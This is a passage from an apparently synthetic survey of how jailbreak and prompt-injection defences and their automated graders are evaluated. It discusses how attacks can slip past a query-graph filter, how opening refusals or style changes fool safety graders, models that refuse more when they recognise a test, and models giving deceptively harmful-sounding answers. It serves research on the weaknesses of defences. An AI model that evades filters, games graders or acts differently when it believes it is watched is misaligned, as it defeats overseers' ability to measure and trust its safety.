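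The information needed for a shortcut was certainly present. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset that a text came from, was right 89.1% of the time from the same Llama activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts among features, which are patterns that another program extracts from the activations and which ideally stand for one concept each. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is

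r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means its usefulness depended on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. That cut-off is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give counts from 7 to 28.

Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources also failed to close the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Deleting the activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, which suggests that the information identifying a dataset partly overlaps with the information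 identifying an attack.

### Leaving out a kind of attack

A left-out dataset may still have a close relative in the training data. Fomin checked this by leaving out entire categories:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Planted instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

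The large fall for harmful requests occurs because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, so the classifier can still learn from one when the other is left out. The small differences in the table are less reliable. Fomin's results for the individual datasets, weighted by size, imply about 68% for planted instructions, not 62.3%.

This also helps explain why Fomin's classifier did much better on AdvBench than the probes in *False Sense of Security*. On the same Llama model, those probes caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench's requests after training on a single collection of harmful requests. Fomin's classifier caught 90.8% after training on 16 datasets, including HarmBench. The greater variety of training data probably helped too.

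*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested detection of each type of jailbreak after leaving that type out of the training data. Detection fell most for appeals to ethics, the type least similar in meaning to the others. Regular retraining does not solve this problem. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector that kept learning from new data caught only about a quarter as many attacks of two unfamiliar kinds as a monitor that did not need to have seen similar attacks.

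### Near-perfect recall on left-out families

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues report that their filter, AdvGuard, caught on average 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false alarms. The attacks try to reconstruct an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives the model, often by sending many related queries.

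AdvGuard looks at the relations between queries as well as at each query's text:

1. A text classifier scores each query separately and blocks it if the risk score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier query in the session, provided that the similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. When a group of linked queries reaches 30, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
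4. If it is, a graph network (a classifier for linked data) decides whether the group is an attack. It receives only the similarity values and the pattern of links, not the text.

For the left-out test, Nayan and colleagues used four attack families, each containing the queries from one published attack method. They tested on each family after training on the other three, with about 2,000 graphs per test, half of them attacks. Recall was 100% for three families and 99.90% for the other, or roughly one missed attack graph in 4,000 across the four tests.

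Because the graph network does not take words as input, it cannot rely on a template or a topic, as many text filters can. But all four families produce many variations on the same request, and the graph records that pattern. Leaving one family out of the training data removes its wording but not this shared pattern. The test therefore supports the narrower claim that a filter trained on some programs that send repeated variations can recognise another program that does so.

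The harmless side of the test was easier still. Nayan and colleagues divided the harmless prompts at random into training, validation and test sets, so different prompts from the same sources appeared in all three. In most of the study's experiments, the harmless prompts came from collections of separate items, such as school mathematics problems and film-review sentences. If the left-out test used the same collections, the graph network may mainly have had to distinguish unrelated prompts from repeated ones. Harmless users also send many similar prompts, for example when they revise an essay or debug a program.

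All folds also used the same method of building graphs and the same program for measuring similarity. Nayan and colleagues chose the similarity threshold and the 30-query minimum by comparing detection results on attack data, apparently without reserving a family for that purpose.

Other results in the study suggest that the left-out test was easy. When the researchers mixed attack queries into ordinary traffic at a ratio of one to nine, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91% to 100%, and it wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. When they hid a mixture of attacks among real conversations from the WildChat collection, recall was 98%, but judging by the reported scores, about a quarter of the flagged queries were harmless. On jailbreaks, which AdvGuard was not built for, it wrongly flagged 10.1% of harmless queries.

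A simpler classifier given summary numbers without the links reached an average accuracy of only 40%, which counts against the idea that the graph network relies on something trivial. However, 40% is worse than guessing if the two classes were equally common, so the simpler classifier may just have been badly trained.

The left-out test contains no attacker who adapts, since the attack queries were fixed in advance. Nayan and colleagues also ran two of the attack methods live against AdvGuard, so that the methods could react to refusals. The attacks recovered between 73% and 95% of system prompts word for word without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. This is better evidence than results from a fixed list of queries, but neither method was designed to get past a filter that looks for groups of similar queries.

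Such an attacker may escape detection, because below 30 linked queries AdvGuard depends on its text classifier, which by itself caught 69% of attack queries in one experiment and at least 95% in another. The study excludes attackers who use several accounts, and its authors accept that short sessions and very varied wording could escape detection. They argue, plausibly, that avoiding every pattern would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they did not measure the added time or expense.

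### Public test requests in training data

The target model's own training data can also include the test requests. AdvBench's 520 harmful requests have been public since 2023, and many later studies have reused them to measure refusal, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). Copies of a public benchmark spread to code repositories, forums and other datasets, where developers collect training text. If a model learns to refuse the published requests in particular, its attack success rate (ASR) on them will be lower than its ASR on unpublished requests.

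The clearest recent measurements of such leaks concern general ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue. Some models wrote out other test questions in full, with the answer options and answers. This shows that test sets get into training data, but it does not estimate the effect on a safety defence.

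Evidence about refusal is less direct. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, before any instruction training, a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for a Llama model and 29.5% for a Ministral model. Its authors think developers may have included safety examples in the early training data, but those examples need not have included the test requests.

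*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a median refusal rate across several models of 94% for harmful requests from well-known public collections and 65% for those with superficial rewording. The models may have learned the published wording, or they may find some phrasings harder to recognise as harmful; the figures do not show which. In either case, a test that uses only the published wording overstates how often these models refuse.

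Developers of defences can check their own training data for test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which describes a method for training models to refuse, reports that none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, although one training set covered the same topics. A search for exact copies is useful, but it misses rewordings and covers only the data that the researchers added. Few outsiders can search the underlying model's original training data.

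Filters have the same problem because developers usually build them on pretrained language models. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, states that public injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern detector of this type, but does not measure this. If the claim is correct, even a leave-one-dataset-out test does not fully exclude the left-out dataset, since the underlying model may have been trained on it.

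### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and sometimes remark there that the request looks like an evaluation. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found such remarks in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They tested QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3, all open models, on harmful-request benchmarks including StrongREJECT. In OLMo 3, the remarks became much more common after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

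Earlier studies had found that models refuse more often when they remark that they are being tested, and that suppressing their internal recognition of the test makes them refuse less. These findings suggest that models refuse partly because they believe they are being tested, and would refuse less in ordinary use. If so, refusal training would look more effective in tests than it is.

Feng and colleagues checked this explanation by finding the neurons (single units inside the model) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same chains of thought. They fixed those neurons at their average level for the other sentences. With 5,000 neurons fixed, remarks about a test appeared in at most 1.4% of runs. Refusal rates also fell, and kept falling as they fixed more neurons.

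But fixing 30,000 neurons also lowered refusal, from 56.5% to 46.4%, on questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test before or after the change. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues traced about half of the overall fall (48% to 57%) to the neurons' direct contribution to the model's internal signal for refusal. The loss of remarks about being tested accounted for 4% to 10%, with a margin of error that included zero. Recognition that the model did not put into words could account for at most the remaining 39% to 47%.

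Experiments that suppress test recognition can therefore exaggerate its effect, because they may also weaken refusal directly. The effect could still be substantial, and this breakdown comes from one fairly small model answering requests from one benchmark. Feng and colleagues also did not measure whether recognising a test helps a model resist a jailbreak.

Work on the largest commercial models mostly concerns general behaviour. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how often a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 voiced suspicion during simulated work. The model did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. This result is weak evidence about a defence's attack success rate, and counting remarks misses any recognition the model does not voice. Feng and colleagues built a probe to detect such unspoken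 recognition, but its AUC for telling test texts from deployment texts was only 0.814.

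## How automated graders err on attacked outputs

Researchers calculate most attack success rates (ASRs) from a program's verdicts. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Of these, 39 used a trained classifier as the grader, 35 used a prompted language model and 13 used people, with some papers using more than one. Anyone who knows how often a grader mistakes failed attacks for successes, and successes for failures, can calculate how much those errors change the ASR.

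### The error formula

Recall is the share of harmful answers that a grader flags as harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Together they give

measured ASR = recall × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

A grader with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% when the true ASR is 50%, because the successful attacks it misses and the failed ones it wrongly flags cancel out. If a defence stops every attack, the measured ASR is still 10%, and if every attack works, it is 90%. The grader therefore makes strong defences look weaker and weak ones look stronger. It multiplies the difference between any two systems by recall minus false-positive rate, which is 0.8 here.

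Solving the formula for the true ASR gives

true ASR = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models used as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with newer methods. The two error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have labelled.

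### Four graders on the same 596 answers

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on the 596 answers in the validation set for HarmBench's classifier. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority view as correct. One grader was the HarmBench classifier itself, and the other three were small open models given a short instruction asking whether the answer complied with the harmful request.

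Gao gives each grader's precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall, but the formula also requires the share of all answers that are harmful. Phi-3.5-mini correctly flagged 175 harmful answers with a recall of 0.648, so the set contains about 270 harmful answers, or 45% of the total. The last two columns of the table are based on that 45%.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Measured ASR (true ASR about 45%) |
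|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% |

The same answers would therefore give an ASR of 53% or 3%, depending on the grader. For the classifier, the correction gives (0.53 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 45%. This result is guaranteed to be correct only because the error rates were measured on the same answers. In practice, an evaluator would apply those rates to new answers.

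Suppose a strong defence lowers the true ASR to 3% and the classifier's error rates stay the same. The classifier would catch nearly all the harmful answers, adding 2.9 percentage points to the measured ASR, and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones, adding another 15.5. The measured ASR would be about 18%, six times the true figure.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the grader's precision. The product equals recall times true ASR, so this removes false positives but doesn't correct for misses. It works well for the classifier, where 53% becomes 44%. Gao warns that it does not fix low recall. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it turns 3% into 2.7%, when the true ASR is 45%. Precision also changes with the share of harmful answers, even when a grader's error rates stay fixed. In the strong-defence example, only 16% of the flagged answers would be harmful, so multiplying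 by the published precision of 0.835 would still leave an ASR of 15%.

The low recall of the prompted judges is weak evidence of what a good judge can do, because Gao used small models, compressed them to run on a single graphics card, and did not tune the instruction. The classifier had an advantage because its own developers put together the test set.

### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate. For Qwen 2.5 3B the difference is about 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the measured ASR moves the corrected ASR by about 19 points. If the two rates are equal, the grader flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

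A more common problem is that error rates measured on one set of answers do not hold on another. Wan and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for text to add to a request, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One researcher labelled the 1,040 answers and found 48 harmful. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of these and wrongly flagged 6 others:

| | Gao's 596 answers | Wan and colleagues' 1,040 answers |
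|---|---|---|
| Share harmful, by human label | 45% | 4.6% |
| Classifier's recall | 0.974 | 0.56 |
| Classifier's false-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| Classifier's precision | 0.835 | 0.82 |

The classifier measured an ASR of 3.2% on the newer answers. Correcting that figure with Gao's error rates gives a true ASR of −16%, which is impossible and so shows that something is wrong. Multiplying it by Gao's precision, which happens to be almost the same in both sets, gives 2.6%. This result looks reasonable, but the human labels put the ASR at 4.6%.

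The recall of 0.56 is uncertain because it is based on only 48 harmful answers (the 95% range is about 0.42 to 0.69). It also depends on one person's labelling rule. Many of the misses were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful.

Comparisons between systems are more fragile still, because a grader's error rates can differ from one system to the other. In Wan and colleagues' data, the classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3. It therefore measured an ASR of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation classifier put the models in the opposite order, at 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals from Llama 3 that mentioned bombs or weapons. A study using either grader alone could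 have declared one model safer, when the human labels show little difference. (The HarmBench classifier's difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they made.)

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true ASR and still produce different measured ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which both systems have a true ASR of 50% and the grader is right on 80% of the answers from each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader has a recall of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

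Correcting a judge's verdicts on two systems with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The difference between the judge's recall and false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

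Fiedler recommends labelling a sample of answers from each system separately. The method that did best in the study, called PPI++, combines the labels with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the test answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. With the same judge in the biology example, the estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. No formula worked well with a judge that bad.

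For a safety defence, separate labelling means checking answers from both the defended and the undefended model, since the defence may change how the model writes. For instance, Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent text when a request is unsafe, and a grader validated on ordinary prose may misgrade it.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of graders on attacked outputs. Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its judgements with people's on a fixed set of answers, and other researchers then use it on new attacks, models and topics. The study tested how each of these changes affects a grader's accuracy.

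Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting repeats the plain request.
- GCG searches with the model's gradients.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same and also uses a judge's verdicts as feedback.
- Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request.
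- PAIR has a second language model revise the request.

People then scored answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They scored the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with those from four automated graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

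The main test used a balanced set of 2,746 answers. Half of the answers for each attack and model were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time, so it flagged a larger share of the harmless answers than of the harmful ones. On direct requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was right 58% of the time. The difficulty of grading an attack can therefore depend on the target model. Accuracy also varied between topics and individual requests, and answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

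A better cut-off score would not have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.64 for GCG.

Nor did combining graders solve the problem. For each answer, the researchers calculated an agreement score

agreement = 1 − H(p)

where p is the share of graders that flag the answer and H is binary entropy, a measure that is 0 when the graders are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. On several requests the graders agreed almost perfectly and were usually wrong. If their errors were unrelated, one grader's accuracy on an answer would not depend on whether the others had failed on it. But for three graders with overall accuracies between 0.51 and 0.59, accuracy fell to between 0.17 and 0.30 on answers that all the others had got wrong. Adding a second grader therefore provides less of an independent check than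 the number of graders suggests.

The researchers released two datasets based on these results. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new graders, contains 971 answers on which at most one grader matched the human label. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose answers were graded most accurately, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%). Part of that gain may disappear on new answers, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. ReliableBench also leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda, so a defence could do well on it but fail against those harms.

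### Attacks that profit from grading errors

An attack can raise its measured ASR by making the grader err. Best-of-N does this, though it isn't designed to, because false positives accumulate over thousands of tries and a single one is enough to count the request as broken. GCG-REINFORCE can do it more directly, because it changes its attack text to get more verdicts of "harmful", whether or not they are correct.

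Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack success rate (ASR) by the grader's precision to estimate how often the attacks really succeeded. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR of all the attacks to the lowest. An evaluator who relied on the uncorrected figures would have put the most effort into defending against an attack that rarely produced anything harmful.

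This correction suits an evaluator who stops at the first flagged answer to a request. With a precision of 22%, one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, and ten have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer if the grader's errors are independent. In practice the chance grows more slowly, since flagged answers to the same request often have the same flaw. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged answers for each request. Best-of-N's low corrected ASR partly results from stopping at the first flagged answer, and someone who kept sampling might get a harmful answer.

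Schwinn and colleagues also report that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, and suggest that optimisation may be fitting noise in the graders' scores. The evidence for this is weak because people rated only answers that a grader had already flagged. Their ratings would also have stayed flat if the attack had got more and more requests past the model's refusal, with equally harmful answers each time. The researchers acknowledge that this selection probably explains why harm was already high at the start.

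### How the labelled answers were chosen

Schwinn and colleagues ran the answers through the downloadable StrongREJECT grader before any person saw them, and kept only those that scored above 0.5. They did this because nearly all answers to an attack such as Best-of-N are harmless, and labelling a random sample would have used up the budget on refusals.

The labels can therefore be used to calculate StrongREJECT's precision, the share of its reported successes that were real, but not its recall, because nobody checked the answers it passed as harmless. The full correction is impossible without recall, and the precision-corrected ASRs are too low by however much StrongREJECT missed.

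The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives the total number of labelled answers as 6,642 in most places but 6,442 in one. The larger number is probably right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 answers and hired labellers did the other 4,272. The paper's ICML listing also gives 6,642.

A more important discrepancy is that the preprint's labelling results list 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages were probably swapped. According to the preprint, each level from 1 to 5 has fewer answers than the one before, so the three harmful levels can't hold more than three fifths of the answers, which rules out 78%. If 22% is correct, almost four in five of StrongREJECT's reported successes were false. That figure is an average over attacks and models that contributed very different numbers of answers, so it should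 not be used to correct the result for any single attack or model.

### Why other studies find accurate graders

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results for some of the same graders. Mu tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, 73 of them successful jailbreaks, with refusals removed. On JailbreakQR, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time and StrongREJECT's prompted version 89.5%. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, was the most accurate at 92.3%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

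Part of the difference comes from how each study chose its answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and graders A and B each have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Each grader is right on 90% of the 1,000, and A flags 90 harmful and 90 harmless answers. People then label only those 180 answers to test B. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B is right on 90% of the 180 too. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it flags all 180 and is right on only half.

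Schwinn and colleagues selected answers in this way, and their results on shared errors suggest that the graders are closer to the second case. The near-chance accuracies they report apply to answers that another grader had already flagged. These figures are relevant to judging whether a reported success is real, but they do not estimate how often a grader is right over a whole test.

Plain refusals, which make up much of most tests, are easy to grade. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4 without any jailbreak, repeated each up to 80 times and graded the answers with the HarmBench classifier. For 91 of the requests, the classifier flagged none of the 7,280 answers as harmful, and most of those answers were presumably refusals. The same classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's set.

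But the absence of refusals does not explain the whole gap. On JailMeter-Eva, which contains no refusals, StrongREJECT was right 93.0% of the time and JADES 95.2%. The answers in JailMeter-Eva came from a single commercial model that writes fluently, whereas Schwinn and colleagues included small models whose answers to gradient attacks may be garbled. The two studies also defined success differently. Running the same graders on a random sample and a flagged sample from one attack would separate these explanations.

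Mu's high accuracies also need some caution. A grader that called every answer in JailMeter-Eva a failed attack would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5%, yet about a third of the successes it reported were false. Its ASR estimate would still have been about 26%, close to the true 22%, because its misses offset many of its false positives. That balance could easily change with another attack. Each dataset also came from the developers of one of the six graders. JADES did best on its own developers' dataset, but it also did best on the other one, so its lead is less likely to be explained by who made the data.

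The direction of the errors differs in other validation studies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated graders against human labels on 600 answers from four models. The combined graders agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the answers. They rarely flagged harmless answers (at most 4.6% for any model) but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. With a recall of 0.764 and a false-positive rate of 3%, a true ASR of 40% would be measured as about 32%. Missed jailbreaks are worse for safety than false alarms because they make a defence look stronger than it is.

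By contrast, all five of Llama Guard 3's errors on 97 answers in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) overstated the ASR. The grader agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of the answers. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether the true ASR is higher or lower than the reported one.

The type of attacker can change a grader's errors too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), the grader, GPT-4o, caught every harmful answer to automated attacks but missed some that people had obtained over several turns of conversation. If the same holds for newer graders, a test that moves from automated attackers to human ones may understate how much more dangerous the human attackers are.

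### Style and substance

Many grading errors occur because the way an answer is written affects the verdict. Gao took harmful answers that each grader had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, such as an opening refusal or a fictional frame, without changing the answers themselves. With prompted judges, at least one of four such additions reversed the verdict for 57% to 100% of the answers, depending on the judge. With the HarmBench classifier, the figure was 3.4%. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 still contained the harmful material. In two of those disagreements, the opening refusal had misled one of them as well.

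The classifier was much less resistant to an attacker with access to its parameters. In 50 steps of gradient search, Gao changed its label from harmful to harmless on 21 of 30 harmful answers. An ordinary jailbreak attacker has no reason to do this, since it makes a successful attack look like a failure. The result matters more when developers train a defence on a grader's scores, because training could find similar weaknesses.

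Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that added opening text can fool safety graders, and that small changes of style are enough to make them miss substantially more harmful answers. In tests with the *Judge Reliability Harness* on four benchmarks, changes in formatting, wording or length could also make a grader fail, and none of the four graders was reliable throughout. A defence that changes a model's tone can therefore lower its ASR without making the answers less harmful. For example, a model that learns to apologise before it complies might be rated safer.

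Graders also make the opposite error, counting an answer as harmful when it sounds harmful but is useless. For example, a jailbroken model may invent a procedure that could not work. Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), both cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that such answers account for a large share of supposed successes. Yan and colleagues also found that judges rely more on malicious-sounding language than on whether the harmful knowledge is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a grader flagged answers consisting only of special marker tokens, with no readable text.

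Whether counting a useless answer as a successful attack is a grading error depends on what the test measures. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its answer could cause harm. Someone testing refusal training may want to count any attempt to help, as HarmBench does, but someone estimating danger to the public should leave out instructions that cannot work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels willing but useless answers as harmful, so the share of StrongREJECT's reported successes that would help a real attacker is probably even lower than 22%.

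Few studies state which of the two they mean. Only 5 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The cut-off on a grader's scale can also change the result. When GPT-4o rated the 1,040 answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

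Some models may give useless answers on purpose. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), also cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, describe models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound harmful and fool graders. These answers then count towards the measured ASR as failures of the defence, although the attacker has gained nothing. Detecting the error requires a grader, human or automated, that can tell whether the instructions would work.

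## Training and testing with the same grader

A grader's mistakes can spread to the defence itself if developers use the grader to train it. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, each training step has three parts:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of attacks.
2. The grader scores each answer, and the score becomes the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

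A harmful answer that the grader misses earns the same reward as a safe one. Training then doesn't discourage that answer and may make it more common. If the same grader also scores the final test, it will miss the same answers there.

### A grader with one blind spot

A hypothetical test has 1,000 harmful requests, 100 for each of ten kinds of harm. Before training, the model gives a harmful answer to 30 requests of each kind. The grader flags every harmful answer of nine kinds, none of the tenth, and no harmless answers. Developers then train the model against this grader until the grader flags no answers.

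| | True ASR | Measured ASR | True ASR on the tenth kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| After training | 3% | 0% | 30% |

The training removed nine tenths of the harmful answers. But those that remain, 3% of all answers, are all of one kind, and an outside attacker can aim at that kind alone and succeed on 30% of single tries, the same rate as before the training. If every request of that kind has a 30% chance on each independent try, at least one of ten tries will succeed 97% of the time.

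Correcting the attack success rate (ASR) for the grader's known error rates does not help here. Before training, the grader's recall was 0.9 and its false-positive rate was 0, so the corrected ASR after training is (0 − 0) / (0.9 − 0), which is still 0%. The correction fails because training removed the harmful answers that the grader catches and left the ones it misses, so its recall on the remaining harmful answers is zero.

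The 3% figure is based on the assumption that training doesn't change how the model responds to the tenth kind of request. The true figure could be lower, because a model that learns to refuse nine kinds of harmful request may start refusing the tenth. It could be higher if the grader misses harmful answers in a certain form, such as a particular language or opening phrase. The model could then learn to give any kind of harmful help in that form, and the true ASR could stay near 30% while the measured ASR fell to zero.

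### One model as attacker and defender

In the ICML paper *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single language model play attacker and defender in turn, and used one grader to reward both roles. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a plain request, trying either to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then answers the rewritten request. Each can reason privately before writing.

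Most of the experiments used WildGuard as the grader. *WildGuard* (2024) describes this classifier, which separately labels whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains h if WildGuard labels the answer harmless and loses h otherwise. The defender also gains r for refusing a request labelled harmful or complying with one labelled harmless, and loses r for doing the opposite. This second part of the reward stops the defender from refusing everything. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

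These rules show what happens when the defender helps with a request that really is harmful:

| WildGuard's mistake | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| None | −h − r |
| Judges the answer harmless | h − r |
| Judges the request harmless | −h + r |
| Judges both harmless | h + r |

The last row has the highest possible reward. A refusal in the same situation would earn only h − r, because WildGuard would classify it as refusing a harmless request. The defender therefore earns more by helping than by refusing when WildGuard misclassifies both the request and the answer.

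The attacker is unlikely to expose this weakness, because it loses h + r when WildGuard doesn't label an attack as successful. It loses a further reward if WildGuard labels the rewritten request differently from the original. Both penalties steer the attacker away from harmful requests that WildGuard mislabels as harmless.

Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, 86.3% of those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. Greater variety should make the defence more robust, but it does not solve the blind-spot problem, because the attacker is still not rewarded when WildGuard fails to detect that an attack succeeded.

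### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt at any Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

The proof is by contradiction. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time, so the defender's average reward would have to be −1. The defender would then do better by switching to refusing everything, which earns at least zero, so the pair could not have been at equilibrium.

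When they introduce the theorem, Liu and colleagues define an answer as "safe" if the reward model gives it a score of zero or more. The trained model in the blind-spot example meets this standard because the grader judges none of its answers harmful, yet 30% of its answers to the tenth kind of request are harmful.

The theorem also does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, a limitation acknowledged in an appendix to the paper. According to the appendix, the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, which suggests that training got close. But that rate presumably comes from WildGuard too, and a defender with a blind spot would reach it just as easily.

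A smaller problem is in the appendix, which extends the theorem to a game where the defender may not refuse harmless requests. The original proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. Substituting a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely could probably fix the proof.

### Training with one guard and scoring with another

Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection that their defence had merely learned to pass WildGuard's checks, and gave three replies. For the first, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model from another developer, and scored it with WildGuard. The table shows the ASR on four sets of jailbreaks, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

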